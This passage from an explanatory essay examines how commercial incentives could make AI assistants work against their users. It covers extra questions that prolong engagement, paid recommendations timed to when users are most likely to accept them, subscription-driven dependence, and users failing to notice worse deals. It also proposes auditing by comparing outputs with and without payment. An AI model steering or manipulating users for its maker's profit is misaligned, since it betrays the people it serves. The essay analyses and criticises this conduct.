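A maker that earns more when people spend longer with the assistant has an incentive to make it ask more questions. In the calendar example, a question reduced utility by 0.2, and the program asked when the probability was between 0.29 and 0.71. If the maker values the extra exchange at 0.1, the assistant acts as if a question reduced utility by only 0.1, and asks when the probability is between 0.14 and 0.86. It therefore questions some users who would have preferred silence and others who would have preferred it to act without asking.

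Better goal inference doesn't solve this. An assistant with a good model of its user can make a paid suggestion when they are most likely to accept it, even if another restaurant would suit them better. It also doesn't have the same reason to defer to its user as the machine in the off-switch game, because a refusal is much less informative for a machine that is trying to maximize sales.

Makers have a reason to keep their agents loyal, since users who feel cheated can leave, but this only works if users notice. In Project Deal, people whose agents got them worse prices rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as people with better agents did. A user who sees only one hotel recommendation has even less to compare it with.

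Charging users directly removes the advertiser but not every conflict of interest. Liu and colleagues contrast a good mentor, who sometimes holds back so that a student can learn, with current AI systems, which they say are optimized for instant and complete answers. A company that sells subscriptions may have little financial reason to change this, because customers who can no longer do a task alone are more likely to renew. That incentive is not evidence that any company makes people dependent on purpose. Users also often want the quick answer, so an assistant that withheld it for their own good would be overriding a clear request.

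The company behind an agent can also change owners. According to the predictions database, Firefly, which Maes co-founded, was one of the first companies to sell personalization and profiling technology, and Microsoft acquired it in 1998. Users who had told Firefly their tastes in music and film had chosen to trust its founders, not Microsoft.

Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit what an agent did, although he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. An editable profile would let a user remove a mistaken preference for expensive restaurants, but it wouldn't reveal that a restaurant had paid for its place on the list. An outside auditor could detect this by sending the assistant the same requests with and without the payment and checking for changes in what it suggests or how often it interrupts.
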